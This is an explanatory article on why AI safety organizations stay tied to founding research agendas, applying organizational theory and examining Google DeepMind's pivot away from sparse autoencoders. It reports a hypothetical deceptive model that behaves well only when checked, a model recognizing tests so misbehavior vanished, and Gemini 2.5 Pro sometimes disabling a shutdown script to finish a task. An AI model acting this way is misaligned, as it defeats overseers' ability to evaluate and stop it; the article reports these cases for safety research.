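# How AI safety organizations become tied to their founding research agendas

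## Threat models, research agendas and what counts as entrenchment

AI safety organizations try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some are small, independent nonprofits that rely on donors and usually have fewer than about 30 staff. Others are lab teams, which work inside the companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable systems of their day. Both kinds usually begin with a few people who share a view of how AI could go badly wrong and who find funding to work on preventing it. Years later their research often still follows from that view, even though AI has changed a great deal, and whether this is a fault depends on why the view has persisted.

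A threat model is an account of which AI systems could cause serious harm, how they would cause it, and what would prevent it. An organization's founding threat model is the one its founders set out to address. Its research agenda is the set of problems it works on and the methods it uses.

### From a threat model to staff and tools

Suppose three researchers start a nonprofit because they worry about AI deception. In their threat model, a company trains a capable AI model by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Training leaves the model with an aim nobody intended and enough information about its situation to behave well whenever someone is likely to be checking. It passes its safety tests and starts behaving harmfully only after the company gives it wide access to computers and money.

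The last part of a threat model, what would prevent the harm, influences the research most. If good behavior in a test is weak evidence of good behavior later, researchers need other evidence, and these founders conclude that it must come from inside the model. Their agenda is therefore mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior from its internal computations. In one project, they train a small model to give false answers on purpose, then look for internal signals that separate its lies from its honest mistakes. For this they hire people who have already trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's internal activity into pieces a person can label. The new staff write software to record that activity, and they build a library of labelled signals and a collection of deliberately deceptive models to practice on. By the third year,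 the organization has staff, code and publications that all suit interpretability, and it has promised its donors more of this work.

The founders could have chosen differently at several points. Another group with the same worry might build test situations in which a model has every sign that nobody is watching, and record what it does. A third might assume that some models will deceive, and design monitoring and access restrictions to limit the damage. The founders could therefore drop interpretability without changing their threat model. They could also stop worrying about deception but keep using interpretability to find hidden triggers planted by a human attacker. Someone who read only the titles of their papers might not notice that the reason for the work had changed.

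Showing that an organization has kept its threat model takes different evidence from showing that it has kept its research agenda. Evidence of the threat model is in the reasons people give in strategy documents and grant applications, while evidence of the agenda is in methods, job advertisements and code. When an organization announces a pivot, meaning a deliberate change of research agenda, its leaders may have changed their minds about the danger or only about the best way to address it.

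### The restart test

An agenda or threat model is entrenched when an organization keeps it but would not choose it if it were starting today with the same evidence. The test for an agenda is whether a fair reading of the evidence would lead the organization's leaders to choose it again if they were starting again with a similar budget and everything now known about AI, but no staff, code, outstanding grants or published promises. If it would, the agenda is not entrenched, however old it is. The same test applies separately to the threat model.

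Judging an organization to be entrenched requires a standard of comparison. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) make this point about organizations in general in *Organizational Path Dependence*. They argue that calling a fixed pattern inefficient always means comparing it with something, and that the answer can differ for a department, a whole organization and a field. The restart test compares what an organization does with what its own leaders would choose if they were starting over. An outsider who thinks interpretability is a waste of money cannot use the test to show that an organization is entrenched if its leaders, after honestly reconsidering, would pick interpretability again.

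The people best placed to say whether an organization would choose the same agenda again were hired by its founders and have defended that agenda in public, so their saying yes is only weak evidence. Better evidence comes from what departing staff choose to work on when they start something new, what agendas recent organizations with the same threat model have chosen, or where leaders direct unrestricted funding.

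An old threat model may have lasted because it is right, so its persistence does not by itself show entrenchment. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, whose 1965 essay began much of the research on this subject, describes a similar case in the version now available as *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010). The building trade's arrangement of specialized crafts, subcontractors and craft unions took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution and survived it. Stinchcombe says it lasted both because it suits the problems of building and because tradition and vested interest protect it.

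A founding threat model may also have lasted because the evidence does not yet distinguish it from its rivals. Suppose founders who worry about deception think their account is four times as likely as a rival account, on which training produces reliably well-behaved models. A new model then passes every safety test. This result is 90 percent likely under the rival account and, because a deceptive model would also behave well under test, 85 percent likely under the deception account. By Bayes' rule, the founders should multiply their odds by 85/90, which lowers them from 4 to 1 to about 3.8 to 1. A sceptic who began at 1 to 4 should apply the same factor and also move very little. Both can read the result correctly and keep disagreeing for years without either being entrenched. It becomes fair to call the organization entrenched when the two accounts predict a result very differently and the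 odds inside the organization still don't move after that result is known.

### Three theories of why old choices last

Research on organizations offers three main explanations. All three come from studies of other kinds of organization, such as manufacturers, airlines and charities, so applying them to AI safety is an inference.

The idea of imprinting grew out of Stinchcombe's essay. Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik, who reviewed the later research in 2013, describe a short sensitive period in which an organization takes on features of its surroundings, followed by a long period in which it keeps them even though the surroundings have changed. For an AI safety nonprofit, the surroundings at founding would include the best AI systems of that year, researchers' worries at the time, and the donors who were then giving money. A group that began when game-playing programs were the most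 impressive systems might still frame its problems in terms of those programs long after language models had overtaken them.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman set out the theory of structural inertia in 1984. They argued that clients, investors and members value organizations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. Reliability requires standard routines and formal goals, which then make change difficult. Hannan and Freeman expected resistance to be strongest in an organization's core: its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology (including its members' skills) and ways of attracting clients and resources. An AI safety group that changes its agenda may disturb three of these four at once. By their definition, an organization has high inertia when it reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes, so a group that needs eighteen months to change direction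 could have high inertia in AI but not in a slower-moving field.

The theory also predicts that resistance to change grows with age and size, and that changing the core raises the risk of closure. Neither prediction has been especially well supported. In *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, Kelly and Amburgey (1991) followed United States airlines from 1962 to 1985, through an abrupt change in the industry's environment. That change did not make airlines more likely to change strategy, and those that did were no more likely to fail. Kelly and Amburgey also report earlier studies of 389 voluntary organizations and 756 day care centers in Toronto, in which changes to the core became more likely with age, contrary to the theory. In another study they review, which is closer to the case of a donor-funded nonprofit, voluntary organizations that changed their sponsorship or service area had a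 higher risk of failure, while those that changed their goals did not. This evidence comes from well outside AI, but it hints that changing backers may be more dangerous to a nonprofit than changing its goals.

Path dependence, the third theory, describes a process that tightens over time. Sydow and colleagues divide it into three phases. At first an organization has a wide choice, though its history already makes some options likelier than others. Then one choice happens to set off a self-reinforcing process, in which each repetition makes the next repetition more rewarding. They name four mechanisms that can drive it:

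- coordination effects, where a shared routine becomes more useful as more people follow it;
- complementarity effects, where practices become more valuable in combination;
- learning effects, where repetition brings skill;
- adaptive expectation effects, where people adopt a practice because they expect others to.

In the last phase the organization is locked in and cannot take up a better option when one appears. The lock-in may come from beliefs, norms or resources, and usually comes from a mixture of them. Even then, the authors expect some variation around a fixed core, which they liken to a corridor. A steady supply of new projects therefore doesn't show that a research group can still change its agenda.

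In *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, a reply to their critics, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) caution that most organizational processes never become path-dependent. They also argue that a path forms because it benefits the organization at first, and becomes a liability when circumstances change and the organization cannot respond.

The theories differ on timing. An imprint is complete at the founding, so its effect should be visible in the first year. Under path dependence, an organization is loosely tied to its agenda at first, then more tightly as its papers attract recruits who write more papers of the same kind. Structural inertia grows with age and size, so a young nonprofit of twelve people should be among the least inert organizations. If such groups turn out to be firmly attached to their agendas, age and size can't be the main reason. The founding threat model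 looks most like an imprint, since the founders choose it openly at the start, while the agenda built on it has more opportunity to become path-dependent.

Mohamed Mabrok, of Qatar University, applies similar reasoning to research. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to an algorithm that always steps downhill and so stops in the nearest valley, which need not be the deepest. Small changes to the current framework bring no improvement, although a very different framework would do better. Graduate students spend years on one set of methods, which gives them good reason to keep using it. Funders ask for preliminary results, which are easier to produce with established approaches. Mabrok illustrates the argument with historical examples but does not measure the effect, and the argument is weakened because nobody can inspect the better framework that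 science has supposedly missed. A single organization is easier to judge because other groups are usually already pursuing rival agendas.

### When an organization changes course

An entrenched agenda is not always a mistake to keep, because leaving it has a price. A simple rule sets the gain against the price. It is this reference's own simplification, taken from none of the three theories, and its use is to sort arguments; any numbers in it will be guesses. An organization changes its agenda when

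w × G × H > S + L

The five terms are:

- G, the yearly gain from the better agenda, compared with the present one;
- H, the number of years for which that gain counts;
- w, the weight between 0 and 1 that decision-makers give the evidence for the gain;
- S, the switching cost, which is the output lost once through retraining, rebuilding tools and staff leaving;
- L, the expected loss of outside support.

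All the terms except w and H must use a common unit, such as a year of one researcher's useful work, with G measured in that unit per year. G should be an average over possible outcomes, so that it accounts for honest doubt about the new agenda. w then measures only how much of a fair reading of the evidence reaches the decision. The rule excludes money already spent because, as Sydow and colleagues note, economists treat such sunk costs as irrelevant to a rational choice about the future. S therefore covers only what the organization would lose from now on.

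The restart test removes S and L and sets w to 1, so the present agenda is entrenched if G is above zero. An entrenched organization can be in one of two positions. In the first, G × H is smaller than S + L even at full weight, and the leaders are right to stay, though they would not choose the agenda again. In the second, G × H is larger than S + L, and the organization stays only because w is low. This is an error of judgment that the leaders could correct without new money or staff.

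Donors may calculate this differently. If one nonprofit loses a grant by changing course, the money can go to another, so L may be large for the organization but close to zero for the field. The same applies to part of S, because researchers who leave take their skills with them. A decision can therefore be sensible for the organization but wasteful for everyone else.

Six channels hold agendas in place, and each mainly affects one term. Hiring lowers w if the staff all joined because they shared the founders' view, since fewer people will then argue that a surprising result counts against it. Leaders' public commitments also lower w, through what psychologists call escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for choosing it. Specialized skills, code and data raise S because a new agenda may need different training and tools.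 Grant terms raise L when the money may be spent only on the purpose named in the agreement. Reputation also raises L if donors give because they know the organization for one kind of work. This division is approximate. A team of like-minded recruits, for example, also raises S if half of them would resign rather than change subject.

Rearranged, the rule requires the horizon H to exceed (S + L) / (w × G), the time it takes for the benefits of the new agenda to outweigh the burden of adopting it. Leaders who expect the decisive period for AI safety to come within two years have little reason to begin a change that needs three years to reach that point, even if they can name a better agenda. Rapid AI progress can also strengthen the case for switching by raising G, because new systems may make the old problems less relevant or let researchers directly study a danger they could previously only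 reason about. If progress halves H and doubles G, the case for switching is as strong as before. The argument that there is no time to change is therefore incomplete without an estimate of what each remaining year on the old agenda is worth.

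## Hiring people who share the founders' view

How much weight an organization gives a surprising result depends on who works there. In 1987 the American psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that an organization's staff become more alike through a repeating cycle he called attraction-selection-attrition. People apply where they expect to fit in, current staff choose applicants who resemble them, and recruits who don't fit leave sooner. The founders start the cycle, because their goals determine who is first attracted to the organization.

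The nonprofit that worries about AI deception could go through this cycle without anyone acting unreasonably. Its first job advertisement describes deception as the central danger of AI, so a researcher who is more worried about criminals misusing AI applies elsewhere. The founders receive forty applications and hire two people they have already worked with. A year later, one of the two decides that interpretability isn't working and leaves to design access restrictions at another organization. The founders replace her with someone who wants to do interpretability. When a later result counts against the agenda, the person most likely to have argued for taking it seriously is no longer there.

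### Who applies

For ordinary companies, the evidence that applicants seek out employers like themselves is weak. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of people seeking similar work and those of the companies' employees and senior managers. The applicants resembled other people seeking the same kind of work, and once Billsberry allowed for that, any special match with the company they had applied to disappeared. They seem to have chosen a type of work rather than a particular employer.

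In AI safety, though, choosing the type of work usually means accepting certain beliefs. Few people apply to an AI safety group without having concluded that AI could do enormous harm, and many reached that conclusion by the same route. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, many prominent researchers say they were drawn into the field by the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) 25 years ago. The article describes a community in London and the San Francisco Bay Area where researchers, their friends and partners, and their funders often live and work in the same few buildings. One example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Its founder and several researchers came from frontier AI companies, and it has hired from funding and recruiting groups linked to effective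 altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives AI risk high priority. The article warns of groupthink but finds the closeness unsurprising in a field that worked almost alone for close to a decade. This evidence shows who knows whom, but it doesn't measure whether acquaintances share a threat model.

A shared pool of applicants also weakens one kind of evidence for the restart test. When a new organization chooses the same agenda as an old one, that choice is much weaker evidence if its founders learned the agenda from the old organization's staff.

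### Who gets hired

MATS, a training program that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, has twice interviewed people across the field about recruitment. For the second round, in late 2025, MATS Research spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and published a synthesis of impressions with no statistics. They described a shortage of senior researchers as the main constraint. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so managers are afraid of spending that time on the wrong person. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation, and give less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications.

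A founder can end up hiring people who share their view without asking about threat models, because the people they have worked with have probably worked on the same kind of problem, and so have many of the colleagues whose recommendations they trust. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for his new team, Dovetail, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" with people he already knew. The MATS interviewees also value research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising directions without constant guidance. An interviewer who considers interpretability the most promising direction may honestly conclude that a candidate who doubts it has poor taste.

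Some employers ask about beliefs. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers said they wanted people who could explain from their own perspective why AI risk matters, and who had ideally made career choices to match. This is partly because these organizations, which have fewer than 50 staff, cannot match the salaries of large technology companies, so they look for people with another motive for joining. BlueDot is not a neutral source here, because it recommends its own free course to applicants as a way to show motivation. Lab teams can be just as explicit about the agenda itself. In 2024, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic was looking for managers who were, among other things, enthusiastic about its research agenda and mission.

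Schneider predicted that an organization full of similar people would become ingrown and resist change, but he still recommends hiring for fit. In *People Management in Work Organizations* (Schneider, 2020), he advises companies to find people who suit the job, the organization's ways of working and its goals. He also tells leaders to keep updating those goals as times change, and to assess candidates with validated tests, simulations and structured interviews instead of relying on a manager's impression. His experience is with large companies. A nonprofit of twelve people will struggle to build such a system, and hiring people its staff already know is an easier substitute.

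The kind of researcher these organizations want also matters. MATS calls someone who creates a new research agenda a Connector, and someone who runs experiments within an existing one an Iterator. In its first round of 31 interviews, in the winter and spring of 2024, MATS found that small technical organizations mostly wanted Iterators. They had very little need for another Connector because a Connector had usually founded the organization to pursue their own ideas. In a later report, MATS found that the preference for Iterators was still strong in late 2025. Replying to a comment on that report, a MATS team member wrote that most organizations have a single Connector, the founder, who brings a new agenda, while everyone else iterates.

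This arrangement could make a pivot easier or harder. Iterators are often less attached to a single agenda than Connectors are, so a founder who changed her mind might bring them along fairly easily. But if she doesn't change her mind, nobody else at the organization has the job of proposing a different agenda. Most of the technical organizations in the 2025 interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the day-to-day experimental work. Hiring a second Connector would give an organization another source of agendas, unless the founder chose someone who shared all her views.

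### Who leaves

People who disagree can also leave. Billsberry describes a 1991 study in which Jackson, Brett and colleagues examined 939 executives in 93 top management teams at American banks and financial companies. Executives who differed more from the rest of their team were more likely to leave. The differences were in traits such as age, education and work experience, so the study doesn't directly test whether differences of opinion make people leave. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* tested personality instead and found no support for the prediction that staff become more alike.

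A change of direction can drive out people who suited the old one. The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley and recorded how their founders had planned to retain employees, select them and control their work. James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton reported in 2001 that changing this employment model raised staff turnover, mainly among the longest-serving employees, and that the turnover hurt the firms' later performance.

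The study offers AI safety only an analogy, because these firms changed how they managed people, not what they researched. But it fits Schneider's theory, since the earliest employees had joined for what the founders offered and the change took that away. A nonprofit whose first recruits came to do interpretability should expect some of them to resign if it turns to monitoring, including some who could easily learn the new work. In a group of twelve, losing three people this way would make the switch much harder.

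Researchers who resign take their views with them, and some start their own organizations. The range of views can therefore narrow at their old employer while it widens across the field.

### How alike staff become

The best-known test of the whole cycle is *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998). It used the scores of 12,739 managers from 142 American organizations who had completed the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator during a leadership course. This questionnaire scores people on four scales, including one from extraversion to introversion. If the people within an organization are alike, knowing where a manager works should help to predict that manager's scores. It did. The organization accounted for 24 percent of the variance in scores, or 16 percent after the researchers allowed for differences between industries.

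Most of these managers were middle-aged white men. The study also measured them only once, so it cannot show whether staff became more alike over time, or separate the effects of hiring and resignations. Its measure of similarity was indirect, because two firms' averages can differ even if each employs people of every type. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a later study of 2,745 managers in 165 European organizations, therefore also checked agreement inside each organization. Organizations differed, but agreement within them was fairly low, at 10 to 39 percent, compared with 56 to 68 percent within countries.

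A more basic limit is that both studies measured personality, and people with different personalities can hold the same threat model. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (2005) comes a little closer to beliefs because it also covered personal values. It used data from chief executives and 467 employees in 32 organizations, and again found evidence of similarity within organizations.

These results suggest a modest tendency toward similarity within organizations. The tendency is probably stronger for beliefs in AI safety, because many AI safety employers openly look for people who already take AI risk seriously, whereas companies seldom recruit managers by personality type. A survey could test this inference by asking researchers about their threat models and comparing the answers by employer.

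### How like-minded staff judge new evidence

A founder may take comfort from finding that all twelve of her researchers agree with her. How much comfort she should take depends on how independently they reached their views. If the errors in n people's judgments have an average correlation of ρ with each other, the average of those judgments is about as reliable as the average from

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

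people judging independently. For twelve people and a correlation of 0.1, the answer is 5.7. If they all read the same essays and trained under the same mentors, the correlation might be 0.5, and the answer falls to 1.8. The agreement of twelve such people is weaker evidence than the agreement of two independent ones.

The organization theorist James March modelled in 1991 what happens when people also learn from the organization they belong to. In his model, reality consists of m unrelated questions, each with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of n individuals has the right answer to a question, the wrong answer or no opinion. So does the organizational code, March's term for the beliefs contained in an organization's procedures, norms and accepted wisdom. His main simulations used 30 questions and 50 individuals. In every round, learning runs both ways:

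- An individual who differs from the code on a question adopts the code's answer, if it has one, with probability p1. This is the speed of socialization.
- The code learns only from individuals who have more correct answers than it has. If, among them, those who differ from the code on a question outnumber those who agree with it by k, the code changes its answer with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k. The value of p2 is the speed at which the code learns.

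The process stops when the individuals and the code all agree, whether or not they are right.

A small case shows what can happen to a newcomer's knowledge. Suppose there are five questions and a nonprofit's code has three of them right. Eleven staff hold exactly the code's answers. A new recruit differs from the code only on the fourth question, where she is right and the code is wrong. In each round the code adopts her answer with probability p2, and she gives it up with probability p1. If she gives it up before the code adopts it, nobody in the organization has the right answer any longer. The chance that the code learns it in time is

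p2 / (p1 + p2 − p1 × p2)

If both change in the same round, the code has the right answer and she can later relearn it from the code. With p2 at 0.2, the chance that the organization ends up with the right answer is 71 percent when socialization is slow (p1 = 0.1) and 24 percent when it is fast (p1 = 0.8). The fast organization settles the question in 1.2 rounds on average, compared with 3.6 for the slow one. A manager who cared about how quickly new staff got up to speed would therefore prefer the fast organization, even though it usually ends up wrong.

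March's larger simulations gave the same result. Slower socialization left organizations with more knowledge in the end, because unusual answers survived long enough for the code to adopt them. He also found that when socialization is fast, a moderate amount of staff turnover increases the code's knowledge. Recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but the code already contains most of what the veterans know, and a recruit may bring something new. In the small case, a fast organization that hired three such recruits one after another would have a 56 percent chance of learning the right answer, compared with no chance if it hired only people who already agreed with the code. Turnover matters even more when reality changes. When March let the correct answers flip from time to time, the code's knowledge decayed without new people, because everyone had come to agree and the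 code had nobody left to learn from.

AI safety organizations may socialize people quickly without meaning to. A researcher who has spent a fellowship under a mentor from the field has absorbed many of its accepted views before starting the job, and employers who need immediate contributions favor such people.

March's model is only a simulation, and it generously assumes that the code can identify the individuals who know more than it does. An AI safety group may wait years to learn who was right on a question such as whether training produces deceptive models. Until then, its leaders have to judge by whose reasoning looks sound to them, which favors colleagues who share their assumptions. March's model also treats questions as unrelated, but the parts of a threat model depend on each other, so a recruit who doubts one part may seem to have misunderstood the whole.

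### Sharing premises and sharing a threat model

Hiring people who disagree also has drawbacks. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, review research on diversity at work, most of which concerns characteristics such as age, sex and education. Differences among staff can increase conflict, weaken cohesion and raise turnover. Other studies in the review link such differences to more innovation and better strategic decisions.

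*Field-Building and Deep Models*, a dialogue between two invented characters on the forum LessWrong, makes a fuller case for hiring people who think alike. Founders working on something new rely on a detailed understanding of the problem to make thousands of decisions, and they would have to explain each one to a colleague who lacked that understanding. One character therefore thinks co-founders must share at least 90 percent of it. But he also says that MIRI researchers especially wanted people who understood their models well and still disagreed.

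People discussing recruitment at Forethought, a small research group concerned with the transition to very advanced AI, considered how much colleagues need to agree. One participant thought it would be frustrating and unproductive to hire proponents of "AI as normal technology", the view that AI affects society mainly through its deployment, which leaves many opportunities to shape the outcome. The participant thought it would be better to invite them for a week to explore the disagreement. The same participant suggested that colleagues should at least accept that AI far beyond human ability is possible and likely this century, and should care to some degree about the long-term future. Disagreement about timelines, threat models and research approaches could then be useful.

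This proposal separates agreement on premises from agreement on a threat model. The premises are that very capable AI is coming and that reducing its dangers is worth a career. People who share them don't have to keep arguing about whether their organization should exist, and can still hold different threat models. Agreement on the threat model entrenches an agenda. If everyone on staff expects the danger to come from deceptive AI, hardly anyone will suggest that a surprising result points to a different danger. Staff who agree only on the premises can suggest this more readily, because the premises are compatible with many agendas.

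The boundary can be hard to keep. Another participant in the Forethought discussion pointed out that common terms in the field, such as "alignment" or even "an AI", may carry assumptions the group would rather not rely on. Staff can also keep believing shared premises after the evidence stops supporting them, and this preserves the organization's whole reason for existing. The same participant wanted Forethought to be able to discover that AI will not be a big deal, if that is true, and to change its mission accordingly.

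A commenter on the LessWrong dialogue proposed that people within an organization should hold similar views while organizations differ a good deal from one another, so that many ideas each get a thorough trial. Under that plan, a few entrenched organizations would do the field little harm as long as groups with other threat models could find money and staff. The plan works less well if all the groups recruit from the same circle of friends and rely on references from the same few people.

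## Specialized staff skills

Researchers who are willing to change agenda may still be slow at the new work. After three years, the interpretability staff at the nonprofit worried about AI deception know which settings make a sparse autoencoder train well and which odd signals are only noise. Little of this would help them design access restrictions, and having to learn that work raises the switching cost S. Skill can also distort how they judge alternatives, because people with years of practice in one method often get worse results when they first try a better one.

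### The competency trap

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, called this problem a competency trap. An organization gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and becomes better at it. It never gets enough practice with a superior procedure to make it rewarding. The organization's results are a poor guide to which procedure is better, because they depend both on how good each procedure could be and on how much the staff have practiced it.

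The gain from practice often follows a regular pattern. Research on aircraft production, which began in the 1930s, found that the labor cost of the nth airframe was roughly

C_n = C_1 × n^(−a)

where C_1 is the cost of the first airframe and a measures how quickly practice reduces it.

Suppose the nonprofit's projects follow the same pattern with a equal to 1/3, so that each doubling of experience shortens a project by about a fifth. The first project took 60 days with the present method, and the staff have now finished 26 projects with it. A new method would take a third less time than the present one at the same level of experience, so the first project with it would take 40 days. The staff now choose a method for their next projects.

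| Project from now | Days with the old method | Days with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| 8th | 18.5 | 20.0 |
| 11th | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 38th | 15.0 | 11.9 |

A leader who tries the new method once will see it take twice as long as the old one and may well drop it. The new method doesn't become as fast as the old one until the eleventh project, and by then the switch has set the team back about 58 working days. The team makes up those days by the thirty-eighth project. A team that does one project at a time would need more than two and a half years to complete that many.

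The trap is weaker when the new method is much better. If its first project took 15 days, the staff would see the advantage at once. Levitt and March expected an existing routine to be unstable when the alternative has far more potential. They also thought the risk falls when people get better at a new routine quickly, and rises when an organization is quick to choose among routines. The trap does the most damage where newer procedures tend to be better than older ones, as is generally true in AI research.

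More foresight doesn't fully solve the problem. *Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) models a rational learner who looks ahead and optimally balances trying new options against using familiar ones. Even this learner comes to prefer options that start well and then decline over options of equal expected value that start badly and improve with practice. A careful founder could therefore have the same bias.

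### How far researchers move and what it costs them

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill et al., 2025) measures what happens when scientists and inventors change subject, using about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2020 and about 1.7 million United States patents. For each paper, the study compares the number of citations to each journal with the numbers in its authors' earlier work. The distance of a pivot is 1 minus the cosine similarity of these two sets of counts. It is 0 if an author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the two sets have no journal in common. For patents, the study uses technology categories in place of journals.

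About 7 percent of the papers with the shortest pivots were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2 percent of those with the longest. This penalty for longer pivots appeared in nearly every field and in patenting, at all career stages, and it grew over five decades.

These figures alone can't show that pivoting causes the loss, because people may change subject when their work is already going badly. Comparing papers by the same author controls for lasting differences in ability, but not for a temporary decline in their work. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied changes of subject prompted by events outside researchers' control. Some researchers had relied on other people's papers that were later retracted, which pushed them toward new subjects. Others moved into COVID-19 research when the pandemic began. The penalty appeared in both cases, so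 selection is unlikely to explain all of it. But a scientist who has to leave a subject suddenly has less time to choose a new one, and may lose more than a team that plans its move.

For an AI safety organization, the study mostly concerns S. A less-cited paper on a more important danger might still be worth the lost citations, and citation counts would not show this. The measure is also coarse, because a team that moves from one kind of machine learning research to another will still cite many of the same conferences. Its pivot will look small even if its daily work has changed a great deal.

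### Google DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI company, made a change of this kind. Neel Nanda, one of the field's founding figures, leads the team. In a 2024 progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on the autoencoders.

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number seldom stands for a single concept, because the model seems to store more concepts than it has numbers and to overlap them. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull the concepts apart. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from f. In its basic form, training minimizes

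‖x − x̂‖² + λ × ‖f‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in f, and λ sets how strongly training favors lists with few active entries. Researchers call each entry a latent and label it by reading the texts that activate it. They don't have to choose the concepts in advance, so the autoencoder might reveal one that nobody expected, such as a hidden goal.

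The team hoped this would give it a readable version of any activation. For months it designed autoencoders that rebuilt activations more accurately for a given number of active latents. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk to other safety researchers, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The team could improve the autoencoders' accuracy, but didn't know whether that made the technique more useful.

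This resembles the start of a competency trap, because the team's growing skill produced better scores, which gave it a reason to continue. Other groups worked in much the same way. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that relatively few studies had rigorously compared autoencoders with standard methods, while most relied on measures such as reconstruction error.

The team then looked for a practical task on which autoencoders should do well. In spring 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful intent in requests to one of Google's Gemma models. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, including unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Some test prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as rewriting the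 text in capital letters.

The comparison was with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns directly from labelled activations. The researchers expected a detector built from a few readable latents to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The opposite happened:

- The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
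- A detector using a single latent could not even fit the training examples.
- A detector using about 20 latents fitted the training examples but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.
- Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the autoencoder seemed to be discarding useful information. The autoencoder did help the team find accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples, including whether they ended in brackets. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could get similar results on that kind of problem too.

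Smith and colleagues said their own result was disheartening but not enough to make them change direction. They lowered the priority of fundamental research on autoencoders because other studies had found that autoencoders had similar weaknesses when used for probing, removing knowledge from models and steering model behavior. Not all of these studies were independent of the team, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan also co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. The team kept autoencoders as one tool among others and considered returning to them if someone solved the method's main problems.

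The team knew far more about autoencoders than most people did, yet a familiar classifier that took few resources outperformed the autoencoders. The team's experience did not keep the old method ahead because the classifier required so little practice. This corresponds to the case in the numerical example where the new method's first project takes 15 days. A rival method that worked only after a year of staff training might have lost the same comparison.

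### From reverse-engineering to proxy tasks

In July 2025 Nanda told Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that he also no longer saw a path to the field's larger ambition of understanding deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking. He had once given interpretability a "low chance of incredibly big deal", but now gave it a "high chance of medium big deal", as one safeguard among several.

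In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* formally announced that the team had moved away over the past year from trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Its reasons included disappointing progress and the fact that models had begun to show behavior researchers could previously only theorize about, such as recognizing when someone is testing them. The team still aimed to make very capable AI go well, so the change was in its research agenda and gives no sign of a new threat model.

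Under the new method, a project begins with an intermediate goal that matters for safety, which the team calls a North Star. Researchers then choose a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models and score objectively. Success on the task should be real evidence of progress toward the goal. They try the simplest techniques before inventing new ones. They can still explore out of curiosity, but they set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found.

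The Google DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behavior fell to zero, apparently because the model had learned to recognize tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one a real conversation, and subtracted it while the model ran. Bad behavior reappeared in about 8 percent of cases. Autoencoders had not produced anything better than this single subtraction. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that the subtracted pattern might itself contain something related to misbehavior, and so cause the behavior it seemed to reveal, but doubts that this happened here.

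In another project, the team investigated a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's own models, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. Rajamanoharan read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt said clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and the team ended the project. Nanda told Wiblin that this was slightly embarrassing for the more elaborate techniques.

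### What the team's skills did

Google DeepMind's team says that the skills, tools and tastes of interpretability researchers transfer well to other safety problems. It lists experience in working with model internals, investigating puzzling behavior in depth, testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer, and making unexpected discoveries. The shutdown project supports the claim, since careful experimental habits were useful even without the usual tools. But the team is assessing its own skills. It also concedes that a scientific mindset is not unique to interpretability, and it does not compare interpretability researchers with researchers from other backgrounds on the same problems.

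The team's skills still affect which problems it chooses. Nanda described the team as starting with everything that might help very capable AI go well, then narrowing this to what seems essential, then to what suits interpretability researchers, and finally to what it can study on current models. This is sensible for an existing team, because its members can do more with problems that suit them and other teams can take the rest.

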